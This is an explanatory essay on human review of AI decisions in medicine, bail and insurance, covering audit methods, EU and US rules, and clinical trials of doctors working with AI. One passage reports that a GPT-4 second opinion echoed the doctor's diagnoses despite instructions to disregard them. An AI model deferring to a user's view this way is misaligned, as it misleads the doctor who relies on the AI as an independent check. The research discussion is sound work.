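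The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisation behind it. Bettelheim quotes researchers at Johns Hopkins, who write that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume that the operator controls the technology.

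A doctor who signs 121,000 denials fits this description better than the radiologists in the mock trials, who could examine the scan themselves and did make a mistake. If a denial is wrong, the patient's letter carries that doctor's name, though the decision came from a list of codes and a process that other people designed. An organisation may therefore want to keep a reviewer even if the reviewer never catches an error.

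### How recommendations provide cover

Blame can influence decisions even when nobody is taken to court. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Pretrial officers could already tell judges whether a defendant's risk score was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The way the scores were calculated did not change. If recommendations affected decisions only through the information they contained, judges who already knew the scores should have kept deciding as before.

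Judges became 50 percent more likely to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, with high-risk defendants as the comparison group. Some of the increase came from judges who hadn't considered the scores until the law made discussing them compulsory. After allowing for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself raised these lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants with only misdemeanour charges and no risk factors, about whom judges could hardly have learned anything new from the scores.

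Albright explains this with a model in which a judge sets money bail when

p × M > q × D

Suppose p, the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or be arrested again, is 0.1, and M, the harm such a failure does to the judge's reputation, is 6. If the judge sets money bail, the chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, q, is 0.5, and the resulting harm to the judge, D, is 1. Then pM is 0.6 and qD is 0.5, so the judge sets money bail. If the judge can tell critics that the release followed an official recommendation, M might fall to 4. That lowers pM to 0.4, and the judge releases the same defendant without money bail.

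The results are consistent with this model, but Albright did not measure how much blame judges expected. Judges may instead have taken the recommendation as a sign of how much risk the legislature wanted them to accept. In either case, the change may have improved their decisions, because a lenient recommendation offsets some of their lopsided fear of blame. A recommendation to detain would presumably increase that fear.

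The judges still often rejected the recommendation. Before the law took effect, they set lenient bail in only 32 percent of cases, although 90 percent of defendants had low or moderate scores. Even after that rate rose by 50 percent, they rejected the recommendation for nearly half of the defendants with low or moderate scores, if not more.

Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that judges changed their bail decisions substantially at first, but pretrial release rose only a little and the judges gradually returned to their old habits. Albright's data end in mid-2013, so the two studies are compatible. Stevenson's result is good evidence against the idea that professionals inevitably defer more and more to a tool.

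These judges decided each case within a few minutes, over the phone, so lack of time can't be what separates them from Cigna's doctors. A Kentucky judge could override the recommendation without anyone's approval by giving the pretrial officer a reason as short as "flight risk". People in a hurry tend to do what is easiest, which for the judges was to decide as they always had, and for Cigna's doctors was to submit a batch of denials that the software had already prepared. The judges' drift back to old habits doesn't show that they were reviewing cases carefully, since a person can override out of habit as easily as agree.

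### How to recognise nominal sign-off

A low override rate looks like an obvious sign of nominal sign-off, but it can also mean that the AI is good. In the terms used earlier, a reviewer who rejects a share h of wrong outputs and a share f of right ones has an override rate of eh + (1 − e)f, where e is the AI's error rate. Here are three reviewers of an AI that is wrong 2 percent of the time:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Override rate | Final error rate |
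|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Rejects at random | 2% | 2% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Signs everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |

The careful reviewer and the random reviewer have the same override rate, but the random reviewer makes about ten times as many errors. If an organisation set a minimum override rate to prevent rubber-stamping, the third reviewer could easily start overriding at random, which would nearly double the errors.

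The override rate is more informative alongside an independent estimate of the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time and a reviewer has approved 5,000 outputs in a row, the reviewer has probably missed about 100 errors. The estimate shouldn't come from appeals alone, because most people don't appeal. Cigna expected people to appeal only 5 percent of PxDx denials. For 300,000 denials, that would be 15,000 appeals, and nobody would look again at the other 285,000. The company would learn more from checking a random sample of those than from counting successful appeals.

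Review time can show that a review did not happen, but not whether a review was good. Nobody can open and read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Clinicians in the middle-ear study typically needed only three seconds for an image, however, so the minimum has to suit the task. Averages can also mislead. If a doctor approves 49 denials instantly and studies the fiftieth for a minute, the average is 1.2 seconds, but one patient has had a real review. The time spent on each case is a better measure, although a file may be open while the reviewer is answering email.

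Planted errors are a more direct test. The organisation changes some correct outputs to wrong ones, mixes them in with the normal work, and counts how many the reviewer rejects. It has to intercept the planted cases before they affect anyone. If a reviewer misses all of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably below 6 percent. If they catch 30, it is probably between 46 and 74 percent. These figures apply only if the planted errors resemble the AI's real mistakes. A reviewer who catches an obvious error, such as a man listed as pregnant, may still miss a dose that is slightly too high. The organisation also needs to count how often the same reviewer rejects outputs known to be right, or it will reward people who object to everything.

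Differences between reviewers help show where to investigate. Suppose a hospital assigns cases at random, and one doctor rejects 6 percent of the AI's outputs while another rejects none. They can't both be applying the same standard. The second doctor may be signing without looking, or the first may distrust a good system. Testing both doctors on the same planted errors would help determine which.

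Comparing each reviewer's override rate across different days is also useful. If a doctor's rate halves on days when the queue is twice as long but the mix of cases is the same, workload probably determines which outputs get a proper review.

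## What would make expert review effective, and does the law require it?

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that some American judges consult when sentencing. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that the tool was imperfect but let judges use it, as long as they exercised discretion over each defendant's score. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rulings and laws like this rely on people to tell when an algorithm is wrong, which people have not shown they can do.

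Green examined 41 laws, bills, court cases and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised that professionals keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, most research suggests that people can't provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure. In London, for example, police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. Green adds that requiring human oversight can do harm, because an agency can answer critics of a faulty tool by pointing to the person overseeing it, and later blame that person for the tool's mistakes.

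The claim about ability is a little too broad. Green acknowledges that child-abuse hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low, and about a tenth of the bail judges did better than their algorithm. Much of the evidence against overrides also comes from tools that were more accurate than the professionals, so it shows that people spoil good outputs, not that they fail to stop bad ones.

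The argument about faulty tools is stronger, because it applies even when reviewers are useful. The expert in the earlier example cut a weak tool's error rate from 30 to 19 percent, but a tool that is wrong in 10 percent of cases would make fewer errors even without review. An agency therefore makes a bad choice if it accepts the worse tool because an expert will check it.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. The proposal is untested. It also holds algorithms to a standard that officials who decide without them don't have to meet, so a useful tool could be delayed for years while officials kept making less accurate decisions. But requiring evidence is reasonable, since a hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch errors before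 it relies on them.

### What four sets of rules require

| Rule | What it demands | Competent review or human presence? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No decisions with serious effects by automated means alone, with some exceptions | Presence in the text, competent review in regulators' guidance |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Systems that people can oversee, and overseers with competence, training and authority | A competent overseer, but not a review of every decision |
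| US exemption for clinical decision support | Software that lets clinicians check the basis for its advice | Neither, since a review only has to be possible |
| California's SB 1120 | A competent, licensed professional decides whether care is medically necessary | Competent review of each refusal |

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them seriously. Regulators have rejected a literal reading, which would let an organisation escape the rule by having a clerk click "approve". Green quotes EU guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and British guidance that a rubber stamp is not enough.

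The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks to use in loan decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, so a bank employee's signature doesn't necessarily take the process outside Article 22. But the test is how much the bank relies on the score, not how well anyone reviews it. A loan officer who reads every file and rightly agrees with an accurate score 98 percent of the time may therefore look much like one who signs everything without reading it.

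The AI Act is more specific. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the makers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough. The doctors in Qazi's trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically, but those who received planted errors still scored well below the others. Article 26 adds that organisations using these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

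Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, the EU or a member state can waive this requirement for policing and border control if it considers it disproportionate. A second check might matter most in work like the London officers'.

These requirements do not apply yet, because lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules shortly before they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, which include tools for hiring, credit and welfare. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amending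 law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. It also softens a general duty on training, so organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. Guidance that the Food and Drug Administration revised in January 2026 describes the information they need for that review. The condition applies to the software, so a product can meet it even if no clinician reads the explanation.

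California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, comes closest to requiring a real review. An insurer may use software to help assess claims, but only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may refuse, delay or change care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Cigna's batch denials with PxDx would have trouble meeting this standard. Cigna could not avoid the law by calling PxDx something other than an algorithm, because the law also covers other software tools.

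None of the four sets of rules specifies how many errors a reviewer must catch, so a doctor who read every file but missed every error could still comply, even with SB 1120.

### Noticing an error and being able to stop it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, people must have relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the time they have.

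Review can fail because the reviewer doesn't examine the evidence or lacks the authority to act on it. Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, saw the dialysis catheter and understood what it meant, but it took a doctor to change the treatment. A better explanation of the sepsis alert would not have helped him. Cigna's medical directors could already approve any claim, but according to former employees they didn't look at the evidence, so giving them more authority would not have helped patients.

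Meaningful human oversight means oversight by someone with the knowledge, time, authority and motive to detect and stop a wrong output. Articles 14 and 26 cover knowledge and authority in some detail but time and motive much less. They set no limit on how many cases one person may oversee.

Reviewers who see one case at a time will also miss some errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many cases. In the heart-sound experiment, a safety officer who tracked disagreements across many doctors might have spotted the AI's early decline.

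The researchers turned the framework into a template and tried it on four uses of AI. In the hiring example, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the checking to the other. The same could happen under the two-person rule for facial recognition. The template can therefore expose gaps in a plan, but the researchers didn't test whether organisations that fill it in make fewer mistakes.

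### AI as a first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 70 American doctors diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the doctor's and comment on both. For 27 doctors, the AI gave its opinion first. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as medical reference sites, then showed the AI their answers and could revise them after reading its response.

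Doctors scored 85 percent with the AI as a first opinion and 82 percent with it as a second opinion, compared with 75 percent using conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, which was not significantly different from the scores of doctors using it. The AI's average came from only 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a modest advantage for the AI alone.

In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases, ordinary GPT-4 barely improved doctors' scores. The larger gain in the new trial suggests that a structured comparison helps doctors use good advice, but prior experience with AI may also have contributed. Only 8 percent of the doctors in the new trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32 percent in the earlier one. The 75 percent figure comes from the second-opinion group's initial answers, so some of that group's improvement may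 come from looking at the case a second time.

The difference between the two orders could have been chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This result doesn't support making doctors commit to an answer first, as cognitive forcing does, but it isn't conclusive, because the AI was usually right and the researchers planted no errors. In the second-opinion group, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

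The trial also showed that an AI's second opinion can be influenced by the doctor's first one. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3 percent of the time when it answered first, and 48 percent of the time when it had seen the doctor's list, despite instructions to disregard it. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation may therefore be seeing their own opinion repeated. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

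### Combining independent answers

Another approach is to have the doctor and the AI answer separately and combine their answers by a fixed rule, so nobody has to judge when to trust the AI. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,133 written cases, with about 40,000 lists of diagnoses from physicians and answers from five language models. A diagnosis earned one point for being first on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on, and more accurate sources were given more weight.

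Suppose the AI has a weight of 1.2 and the doctor a weight of 1. The AI lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while the doctor lists the clot first and heart failure second. The clot gets 0.6 points from the AI and 1 from the doctor, and its total of 1.6 beats pneumonia's 1.2. If the clot is the right answer, the combined list corrects the AI's mistake even though nobody identified it. If the doctor had also put pneumonia first, the combined list would have repeated the mistake and made it look better supported.

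Adding one physician improved every model in the study, although most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, a physician had included it 30 to 38 percent of the time. When both were wrong, they tended to make different errors, so their errors rarely reinforced each other. Models were more likely to share errors with one another than with physicians.

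These were 2024 models or older, and the best of them gained the least from a physician's help. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results for newer systems. In eight of its 150 cases, all five AI systems got the leading diagnosis wrong, and in seven of those eight, so did every physician who answered. Eight cases are weak evidence, and some of the reference answers may have been wrong, but the result fits the worry that as AI improves, its remaining errors will be ones people also make.

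Shared errors can remove most of the benefit of combining people's judgments as well. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants without AI were right 67.8 percent of the time. Their majority votes were right 70.5 percent of the time, compared with the 75.6 percent expected if their errors had been independent.

The tiebreaker procedure in *Beyond AI advice* shows how much independence is worth, because the AI's answer falls only if two people independently reject it. If each person is right with probability p on a yes/no decision, and all errors are independent, both reject a wrong output with probability p² and a right one with probability (1 − p)². In the notation used earlier,

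h/f = (p / (1 − p))²

If an AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases, overrides help only if this ratio exceeds 49. Two people can reach that if each is right more than 87.5 percent of the time, while one person who overruled the AI at every disagreement would have to be right more than 98 percent of the time. Two people who are each right 90 percent of the time would cut the AI's error rate from 2 to about 1.4 percent, although both are much less accurate than the AI.

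Suppose the AI's errors are concentrated in hard cases, where each person is right only half the time. The two people then catch 25 percent of its errors instead of 81 percent, and the final error rate is about 2.5 percent, slightly higher than the AI's alone. In practice, people and AI do err on some of the same cases, as the tiebreakers' poor record on wrong AI decisions showed.

The procedure still beat ordinary AI advice by 4.45 percentage points on average. It needed a second person as a tiebreaker in 22 to 49 percent of cases, which is expensive, but a hospital could reserve its best doctors for that role. When the first person was in the weakest third and the tiebreaker in the strongest, the pair did 17 points better than the first person did with AI advice.

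The evidence for both methods comes from recombining answers people had already given, not from working hospitals. Zöller's method also fits awkwardly with rules like SB 1120, because a formula produces the final answer.

### Reviewing only some cases

Selective review means sending people only the cases where the AI is uncertain or an error would be especially serious. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested selection by uncertainty on 952 questions. The AI alone got 68.9 percent right, and the human participants' majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time. The best rule for choosing between the AI and human answers by confidence got 69.3 percent right, about four more questions than the AI alone.

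The gain could have been larger. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so picking the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to almost 78 percent. But the AI was often about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On questions about detecting deception, its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance.

This is weak evidence against selective review by professionals. The participants were members of the public, the AI was the small model GPT-5-mini, and the study was far too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points reliably. The researchers also noticed that, in one set of questions, people were better at recognising social manipulation and the AI was better at recognising technical threats. Sorting cases by type might therefore work better than sorting them by confidence, but the researchers didn't test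 this.

Selecting cases for review by how serious a mistake would be requires less of the AI, because an organisation can often tell in advance which mistakes would be worst. SB 1120 works roughly this way, since it requires a professional for refusals but lets insurers automate approvals. The argument for selecting cases this way is sound, but it rests on reasoning about the consequences of mistakes rather than on a trial.

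Reviewers may also prefer selective review. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, found this frustrating and ineffective, and saw more value in concentrating on borderline cases. These were small workshops about people's experience, so they don't show that reviewers caught more errors by doing so.

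If experts review only the outputs an AI is unsure of, they will miss its confident mistakes. An organisation can partly guard against this by also having them review a random sample. If they check 1,000 of 100,000 outputs and the AI is wrong in 2 percent, the sample will contain about 20 errors. Finding those won't correct the other 1,980 or so, but it will show roughly how often the AI fails and perhaps what its failures have in common.

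### Audits, planted errors and practice

Gaube and colleagues propose a template in which overseers record the reasons for their decisions so that others can audit them. But a written reason does little by itself. Kentucky judges had to give one when they overrode a recommendation, but two words were enough. The reasons become useful when someone compares them with what happened to the patient or defendant.

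In a hypothetical hospital, doctors override an AI 200 times on yes/no decisions. In 40 cases they cite a specific fact missing from the record, and they are right in 28. In the other 160 they cite general clinical judgment, and they are right in 48. Altogether, the overrides cause 48 more errors than they prevent. If the hospital had allowed only the overrides that cited a missing fact, there would have been 16 fewer errors than with the AI alone. Doctors might learn to cite a missing fact whether or not it mattered, so the hospital would also have to check some of the reasons.

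Such an audit is promising because the bail study found that judges' skill at overriding the algorithm persists. But because of the missing-outcomes problem, audits only work for decisions, such as most diagnoses, where the organisation can learn the outcome whatever the professional chose.

The evidence that planted errors can measure review is stronger than the evidence that they improve it. Several of the experiments described earlier used them to show how much reviewers miss, but none tested whether regular planted errors keep people alert. Dell'Acqua's model suggests that they could. In the earlier example, a recruiter investigated only when the chance of an error was above 10 percent, and so never checked an AI that was wrong in 5 percent of cases. If the employer altered 6 percent of the correct outputs, about 10.7 percent of all outputs would be wrong. A recruiter who lost as much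 by missing a planted error as by missing a real one would then check every case. In practice, people might also become too suspicious and reject more correct answers, which could outweigh the benefit if the AI is very accurate.

Working without the AI on some days might preserve the skills that doctors need to review it, but the evidence is indirect and mixed. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI, and their unassisted detection rate still fell, though the AI may not have been the cause. In *Tool and Trainer?*, participants who trained with AI and then worked without it identified 74.7 percent of true cases, compared with 70.6 percent for those who trained without AI and then worked with it. People may therefore be able to learn from an AI and keep some of what they learned, at least for the length of an experiment. But the difference between the groups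 was only just statistically significant, and these percentages don't account for false alarms.

Patients who come in on days without AI could also get worse care. A hospital could avoid this by having doctors practise on old cases with known outcomes, which would also give them feedback they may not get at work.

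## Should experts give up the final say where AI is more accurate?

A hospital with a very accurate AI could stop asking its doctors to approve the AI's decisions. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health policy adviser, argued in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 that this will probably soon be the best option for some kinds of care. His co-authors were Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, and Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, who have business interests in medical AI.

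Emanuel and co-authors conclude that AI working without a doctor will probably give the best care at five cognitive tasks: drawing out medical information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They also conclude that it will be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. Their essay, whose opening appears in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, starts from the premise that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at these tasks. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose skills. Their second premise, based on the 2024 meta-analysis and the history of chess, is that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms the two working together.

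Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) list the main results behind the claim about the five tasks:

| Task | AI | Physicians | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the patient's complaint | 97% rated favourably | 50% | 159 simulated consultations |
| Prescribing appropriate treatment | 90% | 37% | The same consultations |
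| Putting the right diagnosis first | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 of those cases | Complex cases |
| Finding the best insulin dose | 15 days (median) | More than 56 days | Patients with type 2 diabetes |

A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, at 19 percent lower cost. The physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the comparison exaggerates the system's lead over doctors in normal practice.

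Emanuel and co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations. They also acknowledge that physicians did as well as AI or better in a few recent studies, for instance on cases with atypical features, and that language models can still behave unpredictably when testers try to trip them up. They accept that surgery and childbirth need human hands, and they make an exception for radiology, where they think AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

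Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI, whose model o3 produced the 60 percent in the table, and in Curai Health, a virtual primary-care company run by Neal Khosla. Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with a healthcare portfolio, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. That doesn't excuse the practice, but it makes these interests a reason to check the evidence rather than ignore it.

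A meta-analysis of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI, but the essay dismisses it because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. This is reasonable, since the models have improved enormously. But the essay also relies on a 2024 trial of doctors using GPT-4, which is just as old. The essay's point holds without that trial, because doctors using newer models have also mostly done worse than the AI alone.

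### From test cases to patients

The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that none of the studies took place in real-world medicine, so the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven" (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). The insulin trial did involve real patients, but adjusting one drug is a small part of a doctor's work.

A reader's comment under Prasad's reply explains why the difference between test cases and patients could matter. Before a model sees a written test case, a human expert has gathered the facts, checked them and removed the contradictions. A real medical record may contain a mistaken diagnosis that doctors have copied from note to note for ten years. The commenter once saw a record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening. A doctor reviewing the AI in a clinic may be the only one looking for such mistakes, which test cases don't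 contain.

This objection affects both premises because it suggests that written cases overstate the AI's accuracy and understate what a reviewer adds. The commenter cites a study of 2,400 real patients in which models did much worse when they had to gather the information themselves. Those models are long out of date, and a current one can search a record for contradictions faster than any doctor. But the simulated consultations can't show whether it can find out which of two conflicting entries is true by asking a patient who may not remember.

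Sumant Ranji, a physician, makes a different objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. Specialists in healthcare quality distinguish processes, such as ordering the right test, from outcomes, such as whether the patient recovers. Hospitals have spent decades improving their process scores, but patients have not always done better as a result. Most of the studies behind the JAMA essay measured processes. Ranji cites a large trial in Kenya as an example of the gap between processes and outcomes.

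### The Kenyan trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide much of the primary care in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with an AI and 51 to work without it. The AI, based on GPT-4o, read what the officer typed into the patient's record and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore.

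Independent physicians reviewed notes from 2,000 visits and rated those from the AI group higher. With AI, the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 74 percent higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71 percent higher.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned hospital visit, or harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent). These raw rates are not directly comparable because the groups drew on different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23 percent of the AI group's patients and 9 percent of the control group's. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI (confidence interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent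 higher).

Ranji's conclusion that the process improved but the outcome did not is too strong. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2 to 1 percent, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large short-term benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. One of the researchers points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many of these patients would have recovered whatever the officer did. Even much better decisions might therefore barely change the failure rate. A trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions.

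Another result from the trial fits Emanuel's argument better than Ranji's. The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the AI's most serious warnings, and considered 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians judged 716 of these responses unjustified. Even if those included all 195 cases where the officer fully followed the advice, 521 of the other 805 responses, or 65 percent, were unjustified. So the AI may have had little effect on patients partly because officers turned down much of its good advice. But the physicians had only the records and could have missed a good reason for a response, such as a patient who couldn't afford the drug.

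These results can't show how AI would do by itself, because the trial had no group in which the AI decided. An officer examined every patient, wrote the notes on which the AI relied, and made every decision. The trial therefore compares clinicians who have AI with clinicians who don't. An AI deciding alone might have done better than both groups, because nobody would have rejected its good advice, or worse, because nobody would have noticed what was missing from the notes. Emanuel told Southwick that rules on regulation, liability and payment are holding back real-world tests. In a later essay excerpted by Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla and a co-author ask for experiments that put AI in control. The evidence is a much better argument for running those experiments than for making a forecast for 2030.

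### How accurate the AI has to be

Of the two premises, the one about teamwork has better support, at least as an average. Emanuel told Southwick that if an AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce errors than to find them. The formula used earlier gives the same answer for yes/no decisions. To fix more errors than they introduced, doctors would have to be more than 999 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. A doctor who caught half of the AI's errors could therefore reject only about one in 2,000 right outputs.

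But no AI in the essay's evidence is close to 99.9 percent accurate. If an AI is right 90 percent of the time, the doctor needs a ratio of only nine, which a good specialist with some extra information might reach. The level of AI accuracy at which a doctor's veto starts to do harm therefore depends on the task and the doctor, and a hospital would have to measure it.

Doctors can still contribute to a decision without having a veto. A doctor who feels a swollen calf can enter that in the record and let the AI recalculate. The patient benefits from what the doctor found, while the AI, which weighs evidence more consistently, still determines how much the swelling matters. This wouldn't work for an impression the doctor can't put into words, and nobody seems to have tested this approach against an ordinary veto.

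### Accuracy is not the only issue

The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that AI should assist doctors. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*) that physicians have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Most people probably wouldn't today, but that doesn't tell us who would diagnose the pain more accurately. Whyte also said that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. This is a better argument, because it leaves the doctor a job even if the AI is more accurate. An AMA framework published in August 2026 describes that job as weighing competing risks and making decisions that fit each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals.

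Doctors want to keep the final say partly for their own sake. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, a survey of about 2,700 physicians, 66 percent said they valued their own autonomy more than an AI model's clinical efficacy. The question forced them to choose, which may have made their views seem more extreme than they are. The result is still uncomfortable, because patients go to doctors for effective treatment.

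Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard defend the doctor's role more carefully in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* (October 2026). According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records. But they argue that choosing a treatment also requires judging which risks are worth taking for a particular patient, who often differs from the people in the trials behind the guidelines. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write. They argue that someone has to answer for that deviation, and that this will remain the clinician's role however accurate AI becomes.

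Their argument is strong for treatment and weak for diagnosis, as a simple model of the decision shows. Let p be the chance that a patient has a disease, B the benefit of treating it if they do, and C the harm of treating them if they don't. Treatment is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C/(B + C).

Suppose an AI estimates a 30 percent chance that a patient has a blood clot. For an office worker, the benefit of treating a real clot is four times the harm of taking blood thinners unnecessarily, so treatment is worthwhile above 20 percent. A carpenter would have to stop working while on the drug and considers the harm as large as the benefit, which raises the threshold to 50 percent. At 30 percent, then, the office worker should take the drug but the carpenter should not. A doctor who helps the carpenter refuse a standard treatment is departing from the "technically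 correct answer" without disputing the diagnosis.

If the doctor instead thinks that 30 percent is too high, the doctor is disputing p. Being willing to answer for that claim doesn't make it more likely to be true. It should prevail only if the doctor has information the AI lacks, or a record of being right in such disagreements. The two kinds of reason can be hard to separate in practice, because how sure a doctor must be before diagnosing a disease may depend on how the diagnosis would affect the patient's job or insurance. A doctor could also present a hunch about the facts as concern for the patient's wishes. If doctors recorded which kind of reason they had, the factual ones could be checked against outcomes.

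In the carpenter example, the patient decides how much lost work matters, so the argument supports a veto for the patient more clearly than one for the doctor. The doctor's role is to explain the choice and find out what the patient cares about. An AI may come to do some of that well, and it could have asked about the patient's job.

Accountability is harder to hand over to software. Parsons and Rodman write that a clinician who will answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". But this doesn't always improve the decision, since pretrial judges who answer for a bad release have a reason to detain too many people. And a doctor who takes the blame for diagnoses they can't improve is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Parsons and Rodman avoid that problem by counting ownership as real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision. By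 that standard, a doctor who merely signs the AI's output doesn't provide accountability either.

### Licences for AI

On April 29, 2026, JAMA published a proposal by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel to license AI systems much as states license doctors. Wachter has argued elsewhere that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care and AI alone will be medicine's "economy class", so people who disagree about whether AI is better alone or with doctors can still agree on how to regulate it. IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) quotes their definition of autonomous clinical AI as an agent that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case.

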